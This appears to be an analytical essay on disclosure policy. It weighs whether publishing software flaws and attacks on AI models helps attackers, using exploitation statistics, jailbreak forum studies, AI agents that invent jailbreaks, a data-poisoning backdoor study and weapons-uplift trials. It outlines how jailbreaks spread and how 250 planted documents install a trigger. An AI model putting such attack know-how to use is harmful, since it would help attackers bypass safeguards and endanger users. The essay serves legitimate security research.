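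### What attackers do after publication

Attackers use very few published flaws, even if they can build an exploit almost at once. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compared the public CVE catalogue, which lists most known software flaws, with the security firm VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of all the flaws published in that time, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

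The 1.4% figure is rough because many of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years, and attackers will use some of this year's flaws later. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, partly because the CVE programme has let more organisations issue CVE numbers. The catalogue therefore grows faster than the number of flaws, and the ratio falls even if attackers change nothing. A steadier measure is the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. Garrity found about 200 for the first half of 2026, similar to his figures for 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

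Garrity's figures for flaws that attackers do use also bear on *c*. In the first half of 2026, 23% of these flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025. In those cases at least one attacker evidently had the flaw already, though publication still made it available to the rest. In the other 77%, the first known attack came after publication. Some of those attackers may have found the flaw independently or attacked earlier without anyone noticing, so 23% is probably a minimum for how often an attacker finds a flaw without help from its publication.

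Estimates of how soon attacks follow disclosure vary widely. Garrity's median time from publication to known exploitation, based on VulnCheck's list, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average of three days, a figure from the security company Rapid7. The two companies measured different sets of flaws. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter, 34 of which needed neither a login nor any action by a user. VulnCheck's list covers all kinds of exploited flaws, including old ones that attackers have only just started using. Attackers seem to take months to start using most of the flaws they ever exploit, but they attack the most convenient ones within days.

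Attacks on OpenEMR, a free medical-records system, show both patterns. In November 2026 VulnCheck and others published more than 100 flaws in it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies in seven countries as decoys. Attackers began targeting five of the flaws within 24 hours of publication. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, but the attacks used only six of the new flaws and two older ones. None of the eight appeared in the US government's list of exploited flaws, so the count of exploited flaws depends a good deal on who is monitoring for attacks.

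Most published exploit code doesn't lead to attacks either. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for more than 10,000 flaws published in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, puts the year's total at 48,150, so attackers had used about 480. Even if all 480 had published exploit code, attackers had used fewer than one in twenty of the flaws with such code.

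Much of that code doesn't work, which makes the figure look more reassuring than it should. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws, and that VulnCheck rejects repositories most often because they contain no exploit code. The comparison also can't show what effect publishing the code had. People prefer to write exploits for flaws that attackers would want anyway, so the low rate of attacks on those flaws doesn't prove that publishing the code was safe, just as a high rate wouldn't have proved it harmful.

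### Finding outruns fixing

The low exploitation rate suggests that most published flaws do little harm, but repair rates are much less reassuring. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in mid-November that the year's catalogue had passed 100,000 entries. Other counts were slightly lower, but all put the total at about twice that of 2025.

Glasswing is one of the few sources of figures on how many reported flaws get fixed. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the share with a known patch had doubled to about 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

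VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account. It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and only 15 new ones since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. The 15 is probably much too low, because Anthropic's separate total of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 in September, when Garrity quoted it, to 629 by 2 November. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger doesn't show what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

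On either count, discovery is far ahead of repair, though some of the unrepaired findings aren't real vulnerabilities. No human has checked most of the nearly 12,000 new findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that they may contain false positives. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

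Good reports also take time to handle. Willison quotes the maintainer of the file-copying tool rclone, whose project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. AI helped him sort the reports and draft fixes, but they still took a huge amount of his time.

The two facts are easier to reconcile for someone who runs software than for someone who repairs it. An organisation that can't install every update can start with the few that fix flaws attackers use. Cornelißen explains that the US cybersecurity agency CISA tells federal agencies to do roughly this. The agencies set deadlines based on whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. The shortest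 deadline is three days. Publication helps because organisations can only rank flaws they know about. A maintainer, however, receives the report before anyone knows whether the flaw will be among the 1.4%.

### Objections to shorter deadlines

Maintainers were asking for more time well before the deadlines changed. *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026) relays Anthropic's account from May that several maintainers wanted the company to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. A serious flaw took about two weeks on average to patch. That fits easily into 30 days if reports arrive one at a time, but not if 40 arrive in a month.

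Companies raised similar concerns when Project Zero consulted them. Their main concern was that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to flaws while the companies were still learning to fix them faster. They also warned that engineers would prioritize flaws with a deadline over more dangerous ones without one, and that a company that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero phased in the change over 14 months. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues more generally in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI can't override a process that depends on people and trust.

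The rediscovery formula helps show how strong the objections are. If flaws each take 90 days to fix under the old deadline and the rediscovery rate is 2 a year, someone else knows about the average flaw for 19 of those days. With a 30-day deadline, that falls to about two days if the maintainer finishes in time. If the fix still takes 90 days, it rises to 62, because everyone knows about the flaw for the last 60. The shorter deadline therefore reduces average exposure only if it gets maintainers to finish at least 72% of fixes within 30 days. At a rediscovery rate of 0.06 a year, they would have to finish 99% in that time. This is why a 30-day deadline would have been reckless when rediscovery was rare and is at least arguable now. The true threshold is higher than 72%, because a flaw is usually less dangerous when one outsider knows about it than when everyone does.

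A large company can probably meet that requirement by moving engineers to the work, as deadlines are meant to encourage, but a volunteer who already works every evening can't. Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may add to the pressure on maintainers. It promises to send a patch or workaround with each report where possible, agree on a pace before sending large batches, and allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines also don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

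In response, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public since 26 October, and handles only serious ones privately. Cornelißen explains that over 90% of the reports in recent years fell below the serious level, and that Stenberg hopes more people will help assess and fix such flaws in the open. For these flaws, curl has in effect returned to full disclosure, but for a new reason. The old argument was that companies wouldn't fix flaws unless forced to, whereas Stenberg wants to fix them and needs help.

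Even the old deadline has been too short for many other projects. In November, more than five months after 22 May, Anthropic knew of 629 patches, enough to fix at most about 39% of the flaws reported by that date. In mid-November it gave maintainers with overdue reports of serious flaws another 30 days, after which it plans to publish those reports.

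## Would attackers find the attack without the paper?

People who study ordinary software can count duplicate reports to estimate how often people independently find the same flaw. For attacks on AI models, authors mostly just assert that attackers would get the attack anyway. That claim can mean four things, each of which needs different evidence: that someone could find the attack, that someone will find it soon, that attackers already have it, or that the attackers who matter have it.

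| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does "discoverable by any dedicated team" support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could find it | One team finding it with ordinary skills and equipment | Yes |
| Someone will find it soon | Dated independent discoveries, or tests of how fast new searchers succeed | Only if dedicated teams are looking |
| Attackers already have it | The attack in forums, chat logs or records of misuse from before the paper | No |
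| The attackers who matter have it | Evidence about particular groups, such as seized tools or banned accounts | No |

Almost every attack meets the weakest standard, because the researchers found it. An attack can meet that standard even if *c*, the share of attackers who would have the attack without the paper, is one in a hundred. The phrase in the table's last column, from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, is only a slightly stronger standard. It also implies that less dedicated people would not find the attack, so the paper tells them something new.

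Even proof that one attacker already has the attack shows only that *c* is above zero, and that attacker may not be able to do much harm.

### Jailbreaks on forums and in chat logs

The claim that attackers already have the attack is strongest for hand-written jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) drew on 78 jailbreaks from one public website, starting in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The site's users voted on which prompts worked (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025), so a beginner could start with the highest-rated ones.

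Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The most widespread family first appeared on 8 January 2023, six months before Zou and colleagues' paper. Five of the prompts they tested worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure somewhat overstates how well the jailbreaks worked, because the test included requests for legal opinions and financial advice, which the models often answered without any jailbreak. Most of the people sharing jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts posted only once.

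Many attackers may not know about a jailbreak that has been posted on a forum. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families by similarity of wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small families reached two sites, through two accounts, over 42 days. Another family took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms. Public collections therefore understate what some attackers have. But if a paper had described that attack in the first month, the people already using it would have learned nothing, and many others would have got it more than two months early.

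Chat logs show that ordinary users are inventive. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations and found 16,854 prompts that looked like attempts to get harmful answers. These prompts contained about 5,700 distinct tactics, while three academic attack methods used between 118 and 162 each. Each academic sample had only about 400 prompts, so a fairer comparison is with 666 jailbreaks from public forums. Those contained 510 distinct tactics, or 0.77 per prompt, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for the academic methods. An AI model did most of the identifying, so the exact counts may be somewhat off. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) also notes that people attempt jailbreaks more often on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones, so these logs probably overstate how common such attempts are elsewhere.

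None of this shows that forum users had any particular academic attack. They write sentences, while Zou and colleagues' method computes strings that often look like gibberish and that nobody would type by chance. The forum evidence supports a high *c* for a new role-play jailbreak, but we can infer very little from it about an attack that takes heavy computation to find.

An author could reply, as Zou and colleagues in effect did, that attackers don't need the same attack, only one that works as well. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes results that allow a rough check of this claim. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a jailbreak from the online community succeeded 14% of the time, while four earlier automated methods succeeded 0% to 5% of the time. On GPT-4o, the community jailbreak succeeded 37% of the time, but three of the four automated methods did better, the best reaching 76%.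 So attackers had a free substitute for the automated methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not for the best ones on GPT-4o. Authors who rely on this reply should test the best public jailbreaks against the same model, which takes little effort.

### Do attackers copy academic attacks?

If academic attacks later turn up in real misuse, at least some attackers probably got them from the papers. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Shen and colleagues mention that jailbreaks increasingly appear in underground services that abuse public chatbots, but they don't say whether any of them came from research. Studies of forums and chat logs would miss a criminal group that computes its attacks on its own machines, so the lack of documented cases in those studies is weak evidence that copying is rare.

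The closest thing to a test is a contest in which people attacked models with permission. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed the contest and found that conversations relying mainly on ready-made attacks had the highest success rate of any category. Contestants could use these attacks even though they lacked the time and resources to compute their own. They aren't criminals, but many would-be attackers are also unable to develop such attacks and able to use ones that others have developed.

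### Independent discovery by researchers

When researchers find the same attack separately, that is evidence that someone else will find it soon. One example is model stealing, in which an outsider reconstructs part of a company's model from its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) credits another group with describing in 2023 the same way to extract some of the necessary numbers. But the overlap covers only one step of the attack, and one case doesn't show how often this happens.

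The contest suggests that people converge on some ideas much more than others. Participants used one family of attacks, based on impersonation and fictional scenarios, in 51% of the conversations, so there is a good chance that somebody else would think of a new variant. The remaining conversations were spread over several other families, whose attacks would presumably take longer to rediscover.

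Counts of simultaneous papers would be hard to interpret even if someone compiled them. A group may never publish its attack if another group publishes first, so the counts would miss some rediscoveries. On the other hand, the finders are academics who read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble attackers. Rival papers also don't settle Shevlane and Dafoe's question about a rule for the whole field.

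### AI agents that devise attacks

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly had AI agents search for attacks. This makes it much more plausible that an attacker would find the same attack without the paper, because they may need only an agent, some computing power and patience.

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and told them to keep inventing better ones without human help. Against an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI, the best new attack succeeded on 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, compared with 48% for the best published attack. Against another model, trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. The attacks need access to a model's internal calculations, so they don't work directly on commercial chatbots. The paper defends releasing all of them, arguing that secrecy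 "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway".

The paper's own experiments give that defence some support. Two separate runs against OpenAI's classifier produced quite different algorithms, which succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. Withholding one algorithm achieves little if an attacker can soon get another that works as well. In the opening model, *c* should therefore arguably count everyone who would have an equivalent attack, which makes it higher than a search for exact duplicates would suggest. In a different task, the two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea.

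Another experiment in the paper, however, suggests that agents find attacks quickly largely because researchers have published so many. On a test where lower scores are better, Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 when it started with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with one published attack. GPT-5.5 scored 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 with one attack. Even the agents without the library could search the internet, and Opus found another published method there. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning old ideas, and new ones were rare. But nobody has tested whether the newest paper matters. Removing one attack from a library of 33 might make no difference, or it might remove an attack used in the best combination.

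In some systems the agent also reads the papers. Zhou and colleagues' program searches a database of academic papers for recent jailbreaks, rates how new and effective each one seems, writes code for the promising ones and keeps those that work. It also combines principles from several papers into new attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded 28% of the time, twice as often as the community jailbreak. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* similarly combines parts of published attacks, and reports using at most 5% as much text per successful attack as earlier methods. Such systems can use a new paper even if no attacker ever reads it, which makes it harder to argue that an academic paper is too obscure to help anyone.

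Public tools also seem to prompt several projects at once. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program in which an agent edits code, runs it and keeps the changes that improve a score. *Claudini* applied the idea to attacks the same month, and *AutoRISE* (2026) did so in April, with an agent that rewrites a jailbreak-generating program. In July, *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reported that this kind of automated research had found vulnerabilities in AI agents already in use. The three projects are evidence that researchers take an obvious next step within weeks, but not that the resulting attacks were the same.

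Defenders also search for attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using an AI system to find stronger adversarial prompts while testing safeguards for Google's models. So, as with software flaws, some people who rediscover an attack will be able to fix the weakness.

### Available to some, new to everyone else

An attack can be hard to find but very easy to copy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. Finding them took expertise, but anyone who has one can apply it to a new request by filling in a template. In a similar case from ordinary software, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about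 $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

For attacks like these, governments may be the only attackers who would find the attack without the paper. Suppose that 1,000 people would use an attack, but only five have the resources to find it, and that anyone who has it is equally likely to succeed. If every attacker counts equally, *c* is 0.005, and new defences must prevent more than 99.5% of the harm for publication to be better than silence. But if those five could do 90% of the total damage, the other 995 add only 10%, and new defences need to prevent only more than 10% of the harm.

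An author can reach either figure by choosing which attackers to worry about. The lower one is reasonable if the main danger is a well-funded intelligence agency. It is badly wrong if the main danger is a small extremist group, because such a group wants to do great damage but may not be able to find the attack itself. When authors mention sophisticated attackers, as they often do, they usually show only that the attackers who need the paper least would find the attack without it.

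### What open-weight models change

Attackers can work privately on open-weight models, because nobody else sees what happens on a downloaded copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), and adds that safeguards barely got in the way when it tested recent open models on hacking tasks. An attack developed in private may still fail on a commercial model, though some of Zou and colleagues' jailbreaks did carry over.

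An open-weight model can also do the research. In *Claudini*, Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at devising attacks. Attacks devised by GLM-5.1, another open model, did worse than the best published attack after ordinary tuning, so attackers can't rely on every open model.

If finding an attack takes a very capable model, the gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon attackers could find it without the paper. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap for the best American open model was 177 days. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January at four months. In cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of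 2025. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in October.

These figures may understate how long attackers would have to wait. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Inventing an attack is arguably more like a private test, since no developer can train a model on an attack that doesn't exist yet. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. If a laboratory finds an attack with an unreleased model, attackers may be further behind than public comparisons suggest. Attackers without large computers wait longer, since models small enough for consumer hardware take up to a year to match the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

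No published estimate of the gap covers skill at attacking AI models specifically, and Kimi's result suggests the gap could be close to zero for some attacks. The gap also doesn't matter for a jailbreak that a patient person can find by hand.

### Why "soon" can be too late

AISI treats the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare. Publishing an attack removes that time. If an author says attackers would have found the attack in a few months, then by that estimate the paper gave it to them a few months early.

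Suppose attackers would need *D* months to find the attack themselves, and the maker needs *F* months to fix it after a private report. Attackers then have a working attack for *F* − *D* months, or never if the fix comes first. If the researcher publishes immediately and the fix takes *P* months, they have it for all *P* months. Publication therefore leaves attackers with less time only if

*P* < *F* − *D*

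Publication has to speed up the fix by more than the time attackers would have needed to find the attack themselves. If a private fix takes nine months and attackers would need three, the fix must take less than six months after publication. If attackers would need six and a half months, it must take less than two and a half. If the maker can finish a private fix within *D* months, publishing immediately can't do better on this measure, even if others would have found the attack soon afterwards.

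The calculation treats attackers as a single group that gets the attack all at once, so it overstates the harm from publishing if some of them have it from the start. It still shows why it matters whether "soon" means days or months. If attackers would have the attack within days anyway, *D* is nearly zero and publishing does little harm, but if it would take them months, the maker may need exactly that time.

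### What would settle the question

Companies already hold much of the missing evidence. They receive jailbreaks from bounty hunters and government testers, and they can see what people type into their products. A company could search its records for 50 published attacks and report how many appeared before publication, how early and from whom. Finding an attack in banned users' accounts would support the claim that attackers already had it, while finding it only in bounty reports would show that skilled people could discover it. The company could publish these totals without revealing any prompts.

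The overlap between separate groups of testers would also help estimate how likely others are to find an attack independently. If bounty hunters found 40 attacks and government testers found 30, with six in common, a standard method for estimating animal populations puts the total at 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. Another team that found 30 attacks would then have about a 15% chance of finding any given one. Some attacks are easier to find than others, which this calculation ignores, so 15% would be too low for popular ideas and too high for unusual ones. A company would do better to report each kind of attack separately.

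Attacks that people develop on private copies of open models don't appear in company records until somebody uses them. Experiments with AI agents could fill part of this gap. Before publishing, a researcher could give agents the existing literature but not the new attack, then record how often they find it or something equally good, and how much that costs. The model would need to have finished training before the attack became known, and unlike the agents in *Claudini*, it should have no internet access. If an open-weight model finds the attack overnight for $50, it is probably available to anyone who wants it. If the best available agents fail after spending $100,000, the researcher has little reason to claim that attackers would soon have it anyway.

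## Is knowledge of the attack what attackers lack?

The bottleneck argument is that attackers lack something other than knowledge, such as skill, materials or access. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute stated it most clearly in an October 2025 study of data poisoning.

### The poisoning study

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker has to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers mixed 100,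 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data, which taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour partly because it is easy to measure.

At every model size, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, the largest model would require about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

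Attackers mainly learn from the result that poisoning is much easier than people thought. Souly and colleagues conceded that this could make malicious people more likely to try it, but argued that the attack was already in the literature, that they had released no code or data, and that they had not shown a complete attack on a finished chatbot. Anthropic's post about the study gives a fuller, three-step argument for publishing.

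### Was the number of documents ever the obstacle?

In Anthropic's view, attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into a company's training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer, so learning that 250 documents are enough for an attack changes little.

That is right about people at either extreme. The result is no use to people who can't get anything into the training data, or to those who can already insert a great deal. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That would have been enough even under the old assumption. But the result is useful to people in between, who could get a few hundred pages into a training set but not 155,000. This group may be large, because web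 pages cost little to create. Anthropic wrote in its own post that a small, fixed number makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the number hardly mattered. The researchers didn't test whether one very long page works as well as 250 separate ones.

The paper and the post treat access differently. In the paper's ethics statement, Souly and colleagues say their result adds little, citing earlier work arguing that poisoning web data is practical. If that work is right, access isn't much of an obstacle. Either argument alone could support publication, but they weaken each other, because the easier it is to get text into training data, the more people can use the finding that 250 documents are enough.

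The argument from access also covers only people who were already trying. Others may not have tried because they thought the attack needed millions of documents. Suppose 20 people are trying to poison a model, each with a 5% chance of success, and the news draws in 100 more with a 1% chance each. Each group can expect one success, so publication doubles the expected harm, and it reduces harm overall only if the new defences prevent more than half of that total. A bottleneck lowers each newcomer's chance of success but doesn't limit how many people try. There seems to be no public count of poisoning attempts before and after October 2025, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether publication drew more people in.

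### Can the defender find 250 documents?

Anthropic next argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Jailbreaks differ because the attacker moves last and can keep trying prompts against a finished product. A warning about poisoning is therefore more useful than one about a jailbreak, provided that inspection works.

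Inspection is difficult because so few of the documents are planted. If the clean documents were as long as the planted ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents, and only one in 620,000 would be planted. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would raise about 15,000 false alarms, but the developer could discard them all and lose only 0.01% of the data.

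Missed documents are the bigger problem. In these experiments 100 planted documents never worked, so a filter that caught 60% of planted documents would have stopped an attack with 250 by leaving only 100. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 and get 250 through. A filter can probably spot gibberish easily, but text that reads normally is much harder to catch. The filter that Wan and colleagues tested in 2023 removed only half of the planted examples.

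Planted behaviour is also hard to find by inspecting the trained model, because the model behaves normally until it sees the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues note that the usual evaluations can miss it. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of planted behaviour. They did not test whether such behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. Anthropic counts that later training as another obstacle for attackers. It may be one, but its effect has not been measured, so it is a weak reason to expect attackers to fail.

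The last step is that defenders should not be "caught unaware of attacks they thought were impossible". This is the most persuasive of the three steps because it doesn't depend on any bottleneck. A developer who believed that an attacker needs 0.1% of the data would look for large amounts of suspicious text and overlook 250 pages. Many organisations train models on web text, and a private report could not easily have reached them all. The argument would justify publishing even if the result helped some attackers, as long as developers can act on the warning.

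### How a jailbreak becomes the missing piece

A jailbreak can't make a model do more than it is already able to do. Getting past a model's refusals gains an attacker almost nothing if the model knows little that a search engine wouldn't find. If the model could guide someone through making a weapon, its refusals may be the last obstacle. The same jailbreak can therefore be nearly harmless on one model and dangerous on its successor.

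In April 2024, Anthropic judged that models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks. That judgement was in doubt by 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than earlier models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this decision partly because its own trials had found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons.

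In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same two conclusions. Anthropic therefore still argues that rare expertise is a bottleneck for new weapons, but it no longer relies on a bottleneck argument for known ones.

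Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would give any user roughly what Anthropic otherwise offers only to organisations it has vetted.

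That value is concentrated in a few subjects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Nobody needs a jailbreak for most biology questions, then, and a paper demonstrating one only on those questions would help attackers very little.

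### What novices did with a model

Controlled trials are better evidence than a company's overall judgement. They usually compare people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. If the models answer without refusing, the difference in the two groups' results is roughly the most that a jailbreak of those models could add.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety classifiers. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

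This is weaker support for the bottleneck argument than it seems, because so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

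*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It points to poor choices of materials and methods as another cause of the result, which many readers had attributed to novices' lack of hands-on skill, something no text can supply. For one task, the trial counted 56 people with AI as requesting the correct materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%.

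The people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Still, part of what looked like a lack of skill was a lack of correct information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is the judgement of experienced SecureBio scientists rather than a trial result. The low completion rates are some evidence against it, though a determined attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks.

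On computer-based tasks, models helped much more. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so some participants lacked the ability to use the answers they could get.

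In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, so a new jailbreak for those models would have added little. This version of the bottleneck argument depends on weak safeguards, and it becomes less convincing as companies improve them.

In a larger Amazon trial that tested only planning, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only public tools, and some planned without the model first and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least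 a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans passed that test. Yet experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones. The chemical planners evidently hadn't lacked good instructions, perhaps because they could find similar ones online. So the same kind of help can matter for one weapon and not for another. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model, and in a retest it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

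A more recent trial, reported in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared two models with each other. A small group of novices planned how to reconstruct a virus using either a pre-launch version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Comparing a new model with what people can already use is sensible. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices. That conclusion is surprisingly firm for a small sample with one large outlier, which could easily have missed a real effect.

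All these trials tested novices, who may not be the people a publication helps most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. That would put them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, with enough skill to use help but not enough to do without it. No laboratory trial seems to have tested this group.

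### Hacking, where the bottleneck moved within months

RAND ran a similar trial on hacking for the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks, half with AI and half without. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically skilled people who finished by 5. Most of the estimates weren't statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks even with AI. AI helped most on the first questions, so it may have done more to help novices start than to help them finish. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those who did had to follow up three or more times.

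In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool in which a model carries out tasks by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, and the instructions required no real knowledge of hacking. Skill may therefore be less of a bottleneck than the trial's results reasonably suggested in early 2026. The people in the trial had used older models as chatbots, so we can't tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act.

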